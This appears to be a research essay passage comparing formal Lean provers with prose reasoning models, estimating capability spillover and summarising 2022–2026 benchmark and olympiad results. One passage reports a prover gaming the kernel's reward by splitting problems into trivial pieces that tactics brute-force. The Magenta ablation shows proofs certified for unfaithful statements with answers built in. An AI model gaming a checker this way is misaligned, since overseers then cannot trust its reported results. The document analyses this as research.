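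Szegedy's argument starts from a broad definition of mathematics as anything that people can specify precisely, whether it concerns prime numbers, a computer chip or a physical model. A system that excels in only one area, as a chess engine does, would not impress him. But if a system could learn to reason in virtually any area of mathematics, he would expect it to cope with any science that people had formalised.

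He then asks why such a system should bother with natural language, which seems only to make a hard task harder. He gives three reasons:

- A purely formal system would need a wide range of formal statements for training and testing, and too few exist.
- If the system invented its own definitions instead, it would produce an alien mathematics that people could hardly decipher.
- People would have to formalise each new field by hand before they could apply the system to it.

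To explore on its own, the system would need a measure of which theorems are interesting, and nobody has one. Szegedy concludes that the safest course is to train it on all of human mathematics, which means it must read prose. He expects reading and reasoning to improve together, because better reasoning lets the system fill larger gaps in a prose argument, and better translation gives it more formal statements to practise on. Developers could then adapt it to programming, where it would take a request in English and return a specification, the code and a proof that the code is correct.

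Szegedy also describes how the plan could fail. The first translator might be too weak to start the cycle, or it might learn from its own mistranslations and get worse. It might stop improving because it produces false statements, which can't be proved. Or it might master one field but fail to extend to others.

Much of what Szegedy hoped for has happened. In 2022 *Autoformalization with Large Language Models*, by Wu, Jiang, Szegedy and colleagues, reported that language models could perfectly translate 25.3 per cent of a set of competition problems into formal statements. A few years later the company Math Inc. gave its system Gauss a research paper on packing spheres in 24 dimensions. Auguste Poiroux told Scientific American that Gauss turned the paper, with no other help, into about 120,000 lines of Lean, but that many other fields still lack building blocks in Lean. In July 2026 the mathematician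 Kevin Buzzard told Fortune that a new result from a language model showed the potential of such models to become the "supermathematician" Szegedy had predicted.

Szegedy expected autoformalization to produce general reasoning, but Wu and colleagues were surprised to find that large language models could already translate mathematics, so at least part of that skill came from general training. His forecast of superhuman mathematicians may therefore prove right even if formal mathematics does not produce them. It is also unclear what would count as success. *What is "human-level mathematical reasoning"?* takes up his prediction of a human-level reasoning engine and discusses whether there is just one human level, and which humans set it.

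The argument is weakest where it moves from mathematics to everything else, because that step applies only to sciences that people have already formalised. A system with the skills Szegedy describes would still need someone to supply an exact model of the warehouse, or need to learn to build such models from messy evidence. Still, the proposal undermines Ray's assumption about the direction of research, because Szegedy gave practical reasons, unrelated to any wish to build AGI, why developers of formal provers would want their systems to read everything.

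In later interviews, Szegedy presents the same work as good for safety. According to TWIML AI's *Autoformalization and Verifiable Superintelligence with Christian Szegedy* (2025), he sees formal reasoning as a robust path to AI safety and a source of training data for models that surpass human scientists in specialised fields. Audible's *Inside xAI, and the Bet on AI Math* describes his hope that checked proofs will lead to verified software and to reliable reasoning in chemistry and parts of biology. If he is right, formal mathematics has both a high safety yield and high spillover, but Ray's case depends on spillover being low.

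### Whether an exact reward helps general AI

Many researchers favour formal mathematics because the kernel can score attempts exactly and with little compute. *Formal Mathematical Reasoning* (2024), a position paper, calls formal reasoning indispensable for the next advance in AI mathematics, partly for this reason. A talk at Princeton, *How could a Superhuman AI mathematician come about?*, lists formal verification as one way AI might surpass the experts who supplied its training data.

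Hilton gives a fuller version of the argument. Where a program can easily judge success, as in board games and video games, researchers have needed relatively little effort to reach superhuman performance. Mathematics has followed a similar course, with AI going from struggling with grade-school problems to winning an olympiad gold medal in four years. Progress has been slower where success is hard to judge, as in running a small business. A fixed collection of human solutions cannot take an AI far beyond human ability, so Hilton thinks developers also need a way to generate suitable problems automatically and a reliable way to translate between prose and formal mathematics.

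An exact reward can still give a model very little to learn from. Szegedy pointed out that a Go program gets opponents of the right strength through self-play, and one player usually wins, whereas mathematics has no such self-play and most attempts at a hard theorem fail. Suppose a model has a one in a thousand chance of proving a theorem on each attempt. If it makes 64 attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 6 per cent. Otherwise every attempt scores 0, and the model cannot learn from the scores which came closest. A grader that reads prose could give partial credit for a good idea, but it might also give it for a bad one.

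In the comments, one reader guessed that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had achieved their 2025 olympiad results by making AI better at checking prose proofs, without formalisation during training, since human mathematicians have improved mostly by checking one another's prose. Hilton agreed that formalisation had probably not driven those results. But he thought that training had probably still relied on known answers or reference solutions, which don't exist for problems that people can't solve. He also thought that machine learning is less robust than people and so benefits more from exact checks.

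This disagreement matters for spillover. A kernel can score only formal proofs, so a training method that depends on it may produce a narrow system. The commenter's alternative is a grader that judges prose reliably, and the commenter expected that if it worked, the same approach would carry over to other work that is fairly easy to check, such as much of software engineering. Formal mathematics may therefore advance faster because of its better reward, yet have less spillover per unit of progress. This spillover advantage shrinks if models learn general habits from formal practice, such as planning a long argument or noticing a mistake, and the controlled comparisons of models in Lean and in prose are direct evidence on whether they do.

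Hilton suspects that transfer from mathematics to other abilities is real but limited. He expects that as an AI moves into specialist fields, its progress will depend increasingly on intuitions that are useful only in those fields, and he notes that mathematical training seems to transfer little even in people. He gives more weight to the general research discoveries and prestige that work on mathematics brings. He thinks these, along with tractability, are probably the main reasons companies have prioritized mathematics.

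Comments from people in the field are consistent with that. Jeremy Avigad, who led the Hoskinson Center, said in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) that companies are interested partly because they see combining machine learning with mathematical precision as the key to general intelligence. Two members of OpenAI's olympiad team discussed with Scientific American how a system that writes complex proofs could help lead to AGI. Like Harmonic's fundraising, these interviews are evidence of what developers expect but do not measure spillover.

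### A worked example with invented numbers

The arguments so far differ mainly on how much of the progress in one track carries over to the other. A small model, with invented numbers and arbitrary units, shows how much this matters.

Suppose a year of formal work has a safety yield of 3 and a spillover of 1 + 3c. The number c runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far gains in formal mathematics pass to the informal track. At c = 0, formal work produces a narrow prover. At c = 1, it advances general AI as much as informal work does. A year of informal work has a spillover of 4 and a safety yield of 2 + d, where d measures how far gains in informal mathematics pass to the formal track and help with tasks such as verifying software. The table gives the ratio of yield to spillover:

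| c and d | Formal: yield ÷ spillover | Informal: yield ÷ spillover |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 ÷ 1 = 3 | 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 3 ÷ 2.5 = 1.2 | 2.5 ÷ 4 = 0.625 |
| 1 | 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75 | 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75 |

By this measure, formal work is six times as good as informal work with no transfer and not quite twice as good with halfway transfer. At full transfer the two are equal, as the convergence claim implies. The advantage falls quickly at first. If only a tenth of the possible gains transfer out of the formal track, its ratio drops from 3 to about 2.3. Transfer out of the formal track also matters more than transfer into it. Moving d from 0 to 1 raises the informal ratio only from 0.5 to 0.75, while moving c from 0 to 1 cuts the formal ratio from 3 to 0.75. With these numbers, a funder would learn more from measuring how much Lean training improves other abilities than from measuring the reverse.

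Formal work never falls behind in the table, but this results from the invented numbers. Raising informal work's safety yield from 2.5 to 4.8 would make the two equal at the halfway point. Someone who thinks that AI able to reason in prose will do much of alignment research might well choose a figure that high.

A better ratio also does not show that the work is worth doing. Suppose one unit of spillover does as much harm as one unit of safety yield does good. Formal work then has a net benefit of 2 at c = 0, breaks even at c = 2/3 and does net harm at c = 1. Informal work does net harm across this range. People who think faster general AI does less harm than this, or none, will reach different totals from the same ratios.

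Finally, others might do the work anyway. Hilton points out that companies and researchers already have strong incentives to pursue superhuman mathematics, so one more person makes less difference, for good or ill. Suppose 80 per cent of the effects would have happened regardless. At the halfway point, the yield that formal work adds falls from 3 to 0.6 and its spillover from 2.5 to 0.5. Both are a fifth as large, so their ratio is still 1.2. The informal ratio likewise stays at 0.625, so the adjustment doesn't change how the two compare or whether the benefits exceed the harms. Hilton concludes that work on superhuman mathematics is mildly preferable to other work on AI capabilities but not very different in its effects, and he would not make it his first choice for most people with the right skills.

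The ratio stays the same only if others would have supplied the same share of both effects, which may not be so. Companies have a commercial reason to build strong provers but less reason to write formal definitions for alignment theory or tools for reviewing specifications. If they would have produced 80 per cent of the spillover but only 40 per cent of the safety yield, the formal work would add only a yield of 1.8 and a spillover of 0.5, and its ratio would rise from 1.2 to 3.6. A funder can therefore do better by supporting the formal work that companies neglect than by paying for another prover.

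## Controlled comparisons of models in Lean and in natural language

The worked example depended on c, the share of progress in Lean that carries over to mathematics in prose. Researchers can estimate c by training a model on one kind of mathematics and testing it on the other. Other experiments provide less direct evidence. Some give one model the same theorem in both forms to see where it fails, and others combine prose reasoning and Lean on a single problem.

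### The same theorems in prose and in Lean

*MA-ProofBench* (Pu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on 200 theorems in mathematical analysis, the study of limits, continuity and infinite processes. Half are exercises from undergraduate textbooks (Level I), and half are problems from doctoral qualifying exams (Level II). Human experts wrote the Lean statements with some help from language models. Three other experts then translated each statement back into ordinary mathematics to check its meaning, and at least two had to approve it. The check matters because a faulty statement could make the Lean version of a problem harder or easier than the prose version.

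In the Lean test, a model received the formal statement and had to return a complete proof in a single response, with no chance to compile and correct it. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best, proving 16 of the 100 theorems on Level I and 5 of the 100 on Level II within eight attempts. The best specialised prover, DeepSeek-Prover-V2, proved 9 on Level I and 1 on Level II within 32 attempts.

Three open models, whose weights anyone can download, also wrote one prose proof of every theorem. GPT-5.5 graded these proofs 0, 0.5 or 1, with 0.5 for a proof that was generally right but omitted details or contained minor errors. Its instructions ruled out full marks for a proof that relied on a published result without proving it. Only proofs with a score of 1 count as fully correct in this table, where every figure is out of 100:

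| Model | Prose, Level I (one attempt) | Prose, Level II (one attempt) | Lean, Level I (32 attempts) | Lean, Level II (32 attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 90 | 75 | 1 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 85 | 66 | 7 | 2 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 66 | 42 | 1 | 0 |

GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Z.ai, has the widest gap. It made 32 Lean attempts at each Level I theorem, 3,200 in total, and the reported percentages imply that only two succeeded, both on the same theorem.

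A model grader can pass a flawed proof, so the prose scores may be too high. But only a very large grading error could explain the gap. If half of the 90 GLM-5.1 proofs that GPT-5.5 accepted on Level I were wrong, GLM-5.1 would still have proved 45 theorems in prose, compared with one in Lean.

The models rank differently in the two tests. DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking wrote fewer correct prose proofs than GLM-5.1 but was the strongest open general-purpose model in Lean, with about 67 successful attempts out of 3,200 on Level I, compared with two for GLM-5.1. Luck may explain some of the gap in prose, which was only five theorems on Level I and nine on the other level, with one attempt per theorem. It is a much less plausible explanation for the gap in Lean.

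The models' reasoning traces, the text they write before giving an answer, suggest where the Lean attempts went wrong. On most problems, a model first worked out a proof in prose and then translated it into Lean. Many translations failed because the model used names that do not exist in Mathlib. For example, when asked to show that log |x| is harmonic on the plane without its origin, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 cited `HarmonicOn`, but Mathlib calls it `HarmonicOnNhd`.

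Other attempts were incomplete. In one problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to write a function f(x, y) as the product of x + y and a continuous function g(x, y). It defined a suitable g but put `sorry` where it should have proved that g is continuous on the line x + y = 0. The attempt therefore lacked part of the mathematical argument as well as the Lean code for it. Part of the gap may come from the kernel requiring details that a prose grader would let pass.

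*MA-ProofBench* compares two separate tasks, and the request for Lean code might itself make a model reason worse. *FATE* (2025), a series of Lean benchmarks in algebra, examines this possibility by scoring the prose reasoning that models produced on the way to a Lean proof. Every model tested reasoned correctly in one attempt far more often than it produced a correct Lean proof within 64. The models reasoned even better without being asked for Lean, so the formal task does impair their reasoning, but the main obstacle was translating that reasoning into Lean. General-purpose models also reasoned much better in prose than specialised provers did.

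Some widely quoted gaps between results in natural language and in Lean come from weaker comparisons. *Towards Solving More Challenging IMO Problems via Decoupled Reasoning and Proving* (Liang, Song and colleagues, 2025) cites results on problems from the Putnam competition for university students. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved more than 80 per cent in prose, as judged by people, while DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved less than 8 per cent in Lean. Because these are different models, the gap reflects differences in ability as well as the effect of the format.

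### Prose plans for Lean proofs

*MathCoPilot* (2026) found that models did better in Lean when they wrote a prose proof first. Gemini, GPT and Claude Opus models each tried the same 21 problems both ways. They succeeded in 10 of 63 cases when they went straight to Lean and in 20 when they started with prose, and each model gained three or four problems. The prose step did not help where Lean lacked the necessary background. On one integral, for example, all three models found the right argument but left a `sorry` in the final code.

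*FormalMATH* (2025) reports an earlier experiment with the opposite result, in which provers did better when they only reasoned before writing the Lean proof than when they were also given a prose solution. The researchers suspect that such solutions leave out parameters and case distinctions that Lean tactics need. The models in *MathCoPilot* wrote their own plans, and they were newer, general-purpose models. Either difference might explain the conflict. Prose seems to help when the model can fill in what the plan omits.

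Liang and colleagues divided the work of proving theorems between models. Gemini 2.5 Pro devised a strategy for proving a formal theorem and wrote intermediate lemmas as Lean statements without proofs. A small version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 made up to 128 attempts to prove each lemma, and the system discarded any lemma left unproved. The remaining lemmas served as steps towards the theorem. This produced Lean proofs of five problems from International Mathematical Olympiads (IMO) between 2000 and 2020 that, to the researchers' knowledge, no open-source prover had solved. General-purpose models assembled the final proofs because the specialised prover tended not to use the lemmas at that stage.

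### Magenta's loop between prose and Lean

Lean can also improve answers in prose. Leang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MAGENTA*, built a system that takes a problem in ordinary language and uses Lean to find and correct mistakes in its own solution. The system requires no new training. It connects existing models in a loop:

1. A reasoner solves the problem in prose and commits to an answer.
2. A formaliser writes a Lean statement which asserts that this answer is correct. If Lean finds the statement malformed, the formaliser tries again.
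3. A statement judge, which is a language model, compares the statement with the problem and the proposed answer. It ignores whether the answer is right and considers only whether the statement expresses it faithfully. If not, the system returns to step 2.
4. A prover writes a Lean proof with the prose solution as its plan, and Lean checks the result.
5. If the proof fails, the model that judged the statement receives a different prompt and classifies the error. For an error in the Lean code, the prover repairs the proof and the statement stays fixed. For an error in the mathematics, the reasoner receives the failed proof and Lean's error message and solves the problem again.

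One problem was to count the rearrangements of six objects that, when repeated six times, put every object back in its place. The reasoner misread the six repetitions as seven and answered 1, counting only the rearrangement that moves nothing. The proof failed, and the judge attributed the failure to the mathematics. On its second try, the reasoner found the correct answer, 396, by counting rearrangements according to the lengths of their cycles. The accepted Lean proof instead has the computer check all 720 rearrangements, so it certifies the answer but not the reasoner's prose argument.

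Leang and colleagues tested four reasoning models on 93 problems from the 2025 and 2026 American Invitational Mathematics Examinations (AIME) and a 2026 Harvard–MIT tournament. With one attempt at each problem, K2-Horizon-7B, a small open model, solved 69. A 375-billion-parameter model from the same family and GPT-5.6 Sol each solved 79, and Qwen3.8-27B solved 85. When run inside Magenta, all four models solved all 93 problems.

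These gains do not measure the effect of Lean alone. A reasoner working alone had one attempt, while Magenta allowed up to 32 solutions, 512 statements for each answer and 4,096 proofs for each statement. Magenta also used other models, including a prover with 119 billion parameters, 17 times as many as the smallest reasoner. A fairer baseline would give the reasoner as much computation and a critic that works in prose. These competitions also leave little room to compare the best models, since Claude Opus 5 solved 92 of the problems on a single attempt.

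Two ablations, experiments that remove one component at a time, are more informative. The first removed the statement judge and ran the system on the 30 problems of AIME 2026, in a cheaper set-up than the main test. With the judge, Magenta certified 19 answers, all correct. Without it, Magenta certified 11, and 5 of those were wrong. In those five cases, Lean had checked valid proofs of statements that did not express the original problems. Three of the statements were weaker than the problem or had the answer built in.

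The second ablation removed the feedback, so the prover made fresh attempts without seeing Lean's error messages, and the reasoner was never prompted to reconsider its answer. The system still solved 29 of the 30 AIME 2026 problems, compared with 30 for the full loop. On the 2026 IMO, it solved one of the six problems with 8 to 16 independent attempts at each, while the full loop solved all six. Six problems are a small sample, but the difference suggests that on hard problems the error messages do more than identify which attempt happened to succeed.

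The IMO result used K2-Horizon-7B as the reasoner, with an average of 5.7 mathematical corrections per problem. Leang and colleagues believe it is the smallest reasoner reported to have solved all six problems, though a larger prover and the judges also contributed. IMO problems require a full written argument, and the prose can have gaps even when the Lean proof is complete. The researchers therefore added a judge that compared the two and sent back solutions with gaps. OpenAI's Codex and a former IMO medallist marked the solutions, so the result is not an official score.

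### Choosing among answers with Lean

A simpler use of Lean is to choose among answers that a model has already produced. Developers often have a model propose several answers and take the most common one, which fails when the most common answer is wrong. With Lean, a system can instead turn each answer into a formal statement, try to prove it, and pick one that it has proved.

*Formalize Once, Edit the Rest* (Feng and Shi, 2026) reduces the work of translating answers into Lean. A model ranks eight possible answers by its own confidence. The paper's system, BASE, formalises one and substitutes the others into the same Lean statement. When an answer needs a different form in Lean, a model trained for this writes a short program to convert it. BASE then chooses the highest-ranked answer whose statement Lean accepts as well formed.

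Feng and Shi left out the proof step because provers succeeded too rarely on a single attempt. But Lean accepts false statements, such as "2 + 2 = 5", as long as they are well formed. Checking only that a statement is well formed can therefore catch only answers of the wrong kind, such as a single number where the problem asks for a pair. Passing this check guarantees little, since Magenta's judge rejected about 67 per cent of the well-formed statements it was given for being unfaithful to the problem or the proposed answer.

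BASE was more accurate than a version that formalised every answer separately, in all 12 combinations of four benchmarks and three models. The largest gain was 23 percentage points, and BASE needed about a fifth as many translations. Both systems use Lean, so the comparison does not test whether either is more accurate than a good natural-language method of selecting answers.

### Training on one kind and testing on the other

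In all these systems, people combine the models differently without changing them. The evidence on transfer through training is mixed.

Liang and colleagues compared Kimina-Prover-Distill-7B, a specialised prover, with the model its developers started from. On MATH, a collection of competition problems with short answers, the original model scored 83.6 per cent and the prover 78.7 per cent. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, they scored 16.7 and 11.0 per cent respectively, a difference of fewer than two problems. Training for Lean appears to have made the model slightly worse at informal mathematics.

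The researchers blame the kernel's reward, which a prover can earn by splitting a problem into trivial pieces and letting automatic tactics finish them. In their example, the product of three consecutive positive integers is eight times their sum. Kimina's proof shows that the smallest is at most 6 and has Lean try every value. This could plausibly explain how formal training fails to build general skill. But the comparison involves two released models that may differ in several respects, so it cannot show that the reward caused the decline. Showing that would require training another copy of the original model on prose for the same length of time.

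Training a model on formal mathematics can also weaken its abilities outside mathematics. In *Awakening the Sleeping Agent*, Chung, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied Goedel-Prover-V2, which was made by training the general-purpose model Qwen3-32B on 1.8 million examples of formal mathematics. The training raised the model's score on 244 competition problems in Lean from 14 to 84 per cent, with 32 attempts at each problem. But its score on a standard test of tool calling, the ability to issue correctly formed requests to other programs, fell from 89.4 to about 5 per cent.

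Chung and colleagues then gave the prover 100 worked examples in which a model searches Mathlib for useful theorems and applies them in a Lean proof. None of the examples involved any other tool. After repeated training on them, the prover scored 83.8 per cent on the general test. It also solved 48 of 186 undergraduate problems in Lean, up from 40, but its score on the competition problems fell by two percentage points.

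The ability had evidently been dormant. This should concern anyone who hopes that provers will remain narrow. Heavy training in Lean did produce a narrow system, but anyone with the weights, 100 good examples and enough computing power could restore much of what it had lost. The study measured tool use rather than general reasoning, and it reports the recovery of an old skill, so it does not show that formal training can give a model a new one.

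Some results point towards positive transfer. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) describes a model trained to find counterexamples to false theorems, with a program to check them. The model's score on 500 problems from the MATH collection rose from 13 to 55 per cent. Its rate of recognising true theorems fell from 27 per cent to zero, presumably because it had learned to always expect a counterexample, but reinforcement learning with a different reward later raised that rate to 66 per cent. Training on program-checked material can evidently improve ordinary problem-solving, but finding counterexamples is a different task from writing proofs in Lean. The starting MATH score was also so low that some of the gain may come from learning to give answers in the expected form.

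There is better evidence that training on Lean improves performance in Lean. In *Improving semantic equivalence in research-level math formalization*, Khaitan, Kontorovich and Arora (2026) collected 4,076 examples of how formal versions of research mathematics depart from their written sources, for instance by changing a definition or adding a lemma. Training on Lean code from formalization projects raised the share of complete proofs from 11 to 20 per cent and the share of statements that agreed with the project's own version from 30 to 39 per cent.

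*MA-ProofBench* hints at the same effect. Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano, which uses only about 3 billion parameters at a time, proved four Level I theorems within 32 attempts, while the much larger GLM-5.1 proved one. Pu and colleagues suggest that the many Lean proofs in Nemotron's training helped, though the models differ in many other ways.

The experiments with prose plans show that informal reasoning helps a model while it writes Lean, but not that training on prose makes it better at Lean afterwards. GLM-5.1 is a reason for caution because it is very good at prose proofs but almost unable to write Lean. General-purpose agents that can compile and revise their own code are a different case, because they can correct many of the errors that caused the single-response attempts to fail.

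### Why a gap in scores does not show low spillover

GLM-5.1's scores could be read as evidence that the two tracks are separate. Suppose that a model's success rate in Lean is roughly m × t, where m is the chance that it finds a correct argument and t is the chance that it turns the argument into code that Lean accepts. For GLM-5.1 on Level I, m is about 0.9, and the model succeeded in Lean in 2 of 3,200 attempts, so t is about 0.0007. Raising m to 1 would add almost nothing to the Lean score, whereas raising t to 0.5 would lift it to 45 per cent without any improvement in mathematical reasoning. A model could therefore improve a great deal in Lean without getting better at proofs in prose.

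A gap between a model's scores in prose and in Lean does not show that training in Lean would improve only its Lean ability. The gap compares two abilities at one moment, whereas spillover is a change in one ability caused by work on another. For example, a model might score 60 per cent in prose and 5 per cent in Lean, then 70 and 15 after a year of Lean training. The gap is still 55 points, even though the prose score rose as much as the Lean score. If the prose score had stayed at 60, there would have been no spillover, but the gap would have shrunk to 45 points.

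Skills that remain separate inside each model can also spill over when people combine the models. In Magenta, the reasoner's parameters never change, but a better formaliser or prover could still improve the system's prose answers by exposing more of the reasoner's mistakes. A developer could then train the next reasoner on the corrected solutions. A test of the prover alone would not detect this spillover.

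To estimate c, researchers could train three copies of one model with equal computation, the first on Lean proofs, the second on prose proofs and the third on unrelated text, and then test all three in Lean, in prose and on tasks outside mathematics. If, compared with unrelated text, prose training raised the prose score by 8 points and Lean training raised it by 2, c would be about 0.25. The ratio of safety yield to spillover for formal work in the earlier model would then be about 1.7, down from 3 with no transfer. Repeating the test with the models inside a system like Magenta would also include the spillover from using them together.

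## The record of olympiad and benchmark systems, 2022 to 2026

The record of AI systems in mathematics competitions is rougher evidence about transfer than training three copies of one model would provide, since any two systems differ in many ways at once, but it includes some of the strongest models. It can also test the convergence claim. If that claim is right, the general-purpose models that do best in prose should also do best in Lean once they have suitable tools. Specialised systems should instead keep a lead in Lean, even as general-purpose models improve, if narrow provers can advance separately.

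### OpenAI's prover and AlphaProof

In February 2022 OpenAI announced a prover for Lean that could solve various American high-school competition problems and two problems adapted from the IMO. A language model proposed tactics, a search program tried them, and every proof Lean accepted became training data for the next version. The prover solved about 41 per cent of a standard set of competition problems, up from a previous best of 29 per cent.

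AlphaProof ran a similar cycle on a much larger scale. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes how it worked:

1. A version of Gemini translated about a million problems from prose into Lean. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a press release for the paper on AlphaProof in Nature, gives a total of 80 million formal statements, presumably because Gemini produced many versions of each problem.
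2. For each statement, a language model proposed proof steps and a search explored combinations of them, looking for either a proof or a disproof. A mistranslated statement that turned out to be false was therefore still useful, because Lean can check a disproof too.
3. The results that Lean accepted served as rewards for reinforcement learning with AlphaZero, an algorithm that had earlier taught itself chess and Go.
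4. During the contest, AlphaProof generated variations of each problem and trained on those it could solve until it found a full solution to the original.

At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five human contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system for geometry, solved a fourth, and neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers gave the solutions 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. One solution took minutes and the others took up to three days, while contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours. People had translated the problems into formal language by hand.

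AlphaProof is the best example of a strong prover that learned mainly from the kernel, yet it depended on general language ability. It needed Gemini for the translations, and its prover started from a language model already trained on other data. An olympiad problem may also ask for a value, which someone has to propose before Lean can check a proof that it is right. DeepMind credits a group with building "informal systems such as final answer determination". The company also tried a natural-language system on the same six problems, but said only that the results were promising.

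### Prose catches up at the 2025 olympiad

A year later, natural-language systems did better than AlphaProof had. Liu's *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) records that Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think and an experimental general-purpose model from OpenAI each scored 35 out of 42, enough for gold. Both solved five problems in prose within the contest's time limits. The IMO certified DeepMind's result, while former medallists graded OpenAI's.

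Systems that wrote Lean reached a similar level. *LEAP* (Kung, Song and colleagues, 2026) credits Aristotle, Harmonic's prover, with a gold-medal score. ByteDance reported that its Seed-Prover proved five problems, one of them after the contest period ended. Lean's kernel could check these proofs without human graders. However, the Lean entries did not work under the same time limits as the prose ones, so the similar scores do not mean that Lean was equally efficient.

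Asher (2025) started a discussion of the results, *OpenAI IMO Gold Medal*, on the Lean community's chat forum. According to Asher, OpenAI's model used no tools during the contest, including Lean. He saw a shift from training models specifically for Lean towards giving general-purpose models the tools to use it. Jason Rute, who created the forum's machine learning section, recalled that in 2024 Lean had been the only way to do well at the IMO. Another participant quoted DeepMind's announcement, in which the company described its 2025 approach as "based purely on natural language" but added that work on AlphaProof continued.

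These results count against the strongest version of the convergence claim, that neither track can advance without the other, since the natural-language systems improved to gold-medal level without writing Lean proofs in the contest. But Lean may have helped in training. One participant noticed the AlphaProof team in DeepMind's acknowledgements and wondered whether the company had used Lean to train a model that checks prose. Another doubted that OpenAI's model was as general as the company suggested, because a general training method can produce a specialist, as it did with Go. Neither company had disclosed enough to settle either question. A forum member quoted Terence Tao as saying that he would not comment on self-reported results unless the developers had disclosed their methods before the competition.

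### Full marks in 2026

In July 2026 two Chinese companies announced perfect scores at the IMO, Huawei for its system Celia and RedNote (Xiaohongshu) for its language model dots-note-3.0. Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reported that RedNote's was the first perfect score by an AI model. According to The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026), developers received the problems after the contestants had finished and had a time limit for submitting solutions. RedNote said that the rules forbade human help and that the IMO's organisers graded the work. Seven of the 666 human contestants got full marks.

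Deedy Das, an investor at Menlo Ventures, gave the same problems to systems from OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot AI and Axiom Math, and reported 42 points for each. These scores are weaker evidence because, as Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) points out, AI agents based on Claude did the grading, and Claude's developer, Anthropic, had a model in the test. Magenta, the system that loops between prose and Lean, also solved all six problems, but its solutions were not officially graded.

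So many systems now score at or near full marks on the IMO that it can no longer show whether formal or informal systems are ahead. Formal systems had an advantage there in 2024, but it disappeared within a year.

### Numina-Lean-Agent

The Putnam competition gives a clearer comparison, because several teams tried to prove all 12 of its 2025 problems in Lean. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Numina-Lean-Agent*, used no specialised prover. They ran Claude Opus 4.5 inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which lets a model edit files, run programs and respond to the results. They added four kinds of tool:

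- Lean's error messages and its account of what remains to be proved;
- a search engine for theorems in Lean libraries;
- an informal prover, in which Gemini 3 Pro writes a prose proof and then checks it, for up to 20 rounds, until three separate checks all find it correct;
- a way to ask other language models for advice.

The agent solved eleven problems with the informal prover and four without it. A better source of prose arguments therefore nearly tripled the number of Lean proofs, although neither model was retrained. Revising a prose proof in response to criticism also helped. On one problem, it led to a Lean proof within 5 rounds, while writing independent proofs had not done so after 10.

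The twelfth problem, A5, required more help from the researchers. The agent had repeatedly got stuck on one lemma in earlier runs. Liu and colleagues suspected that its working text had grown too long, so they gave the lemma to a separate agent that could use hints from GPT-5.2. They budgeted about $50 for most problems, $300 for B6 and $1,000 for A5, for a total of roughly $1,800. The agent achieved its perfect score after the researchers had studied its failures, so the score is not the result of a blind test.

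Other teams' results on the same 12 problems come from Liu and colleagues, Kung and colleagues, and *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026):

| System | Models it uses | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, 128 single responses | General-purpose | 0 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, 128 single responses | Specialised | 0 |
| Hilbert | Both of the above | 4 |
| Aristotle | Includes specialised components | 9 or 10 |
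| Seed-Prover 1.5 | Specialised, with tool use | 11 |
| AxiomProver | Proprietary multi-agent system | 12 |
| Numina-Lean-Agent | General-purpose | 12 |
| LEAP | General-purpose | 12 |

Liu and colleagues credit Aristotle with ten solutions, while Kung and colleagues report nine from two runs. Only A5 appears in both lists of failures, so a difference of one or two problems between systems may be luck. The companies and teams that built the three systems with perfect scores reported those scores themselves.

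In *Import AI 442*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, took Numina-Lean-Agent as a sign that the field was moving from specialised mathematics models to general-purpose ones with the right tools. Clark has an interest in that conclusion, since his company sells the model and the coding agent that the system uses. The Putnam results support him only in part, because they show that general-purpose models can match the best systems with specialised components, but not that they outperform them.

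### Changing the model and changing the software around it

LEAP, a system built by Google researchers, allows a closer look at where such gains come from. It uses Gemini 3.1 Pro without extra training for Lean. Given a theorem, the model writes a prose proof, translates it into Lean and corrects it in response to errors. If that fails, it plans a proof that uses simpler lemmas, and Lean checks that the theorem would follow from them. LEAP keeps all the lemmas in a shared record, so a lemma proved in one attempt can be used in any other.

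Kung and colleagues tested it on 60 olympiad-style problems that Lean experts had formalised by hand, half of them in a harder "Advanced" set. The table converts their percentages into numbers of problems:

| System | Basic (of 30) | Advanced (of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, 128 single responses | 3 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, 128 single responses | 6 | 1 |
| Aristotle | 23 | 6 |
| Numina-Lean-Agent with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13 | 7 |
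| Numina-Lean-Agent with Claude Opus 4.5 | 23 | 13 |
| LEAP with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25 | 17 |

Replacing Gemini with Claude as the main model in Numina-Lean-Agent raised the total from 20 to 36. Keeping Gemini but replacing the agent software with LEAP raised it from 20 to 42. The software around the model made at least as much difference as the choice of model. However, Google's researchers had adapted a rival's agent to run on Gemini alone, and its developers might have got better results from it.

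Much of the recent progress in Lean may therefore have come from work that leaves the model itself unchanged. This work can still spill over into the informal track, because developers can use a design from either track in the other. Liu's notes, for example, describe Danus, a system in which several agents prove theorems in ordinary prose and store verified facts in a shared graph much like LEAP's.

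Another LEAP experiment suggests why general ability matters so much. On the Basic set, each model got one attempt and up to 20 chances to correct it using Lean's error messages. Gemini solved 11 problems this way, up from 6 with 128 independent attempts, while Goedel-Prover solved 2, down from 3. To correct a proof, a model must understand the error, remember what it has tried and change its plan, and training it to write Lean proofs does not alone teach these skills.

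### Claude Code as a proof engineer

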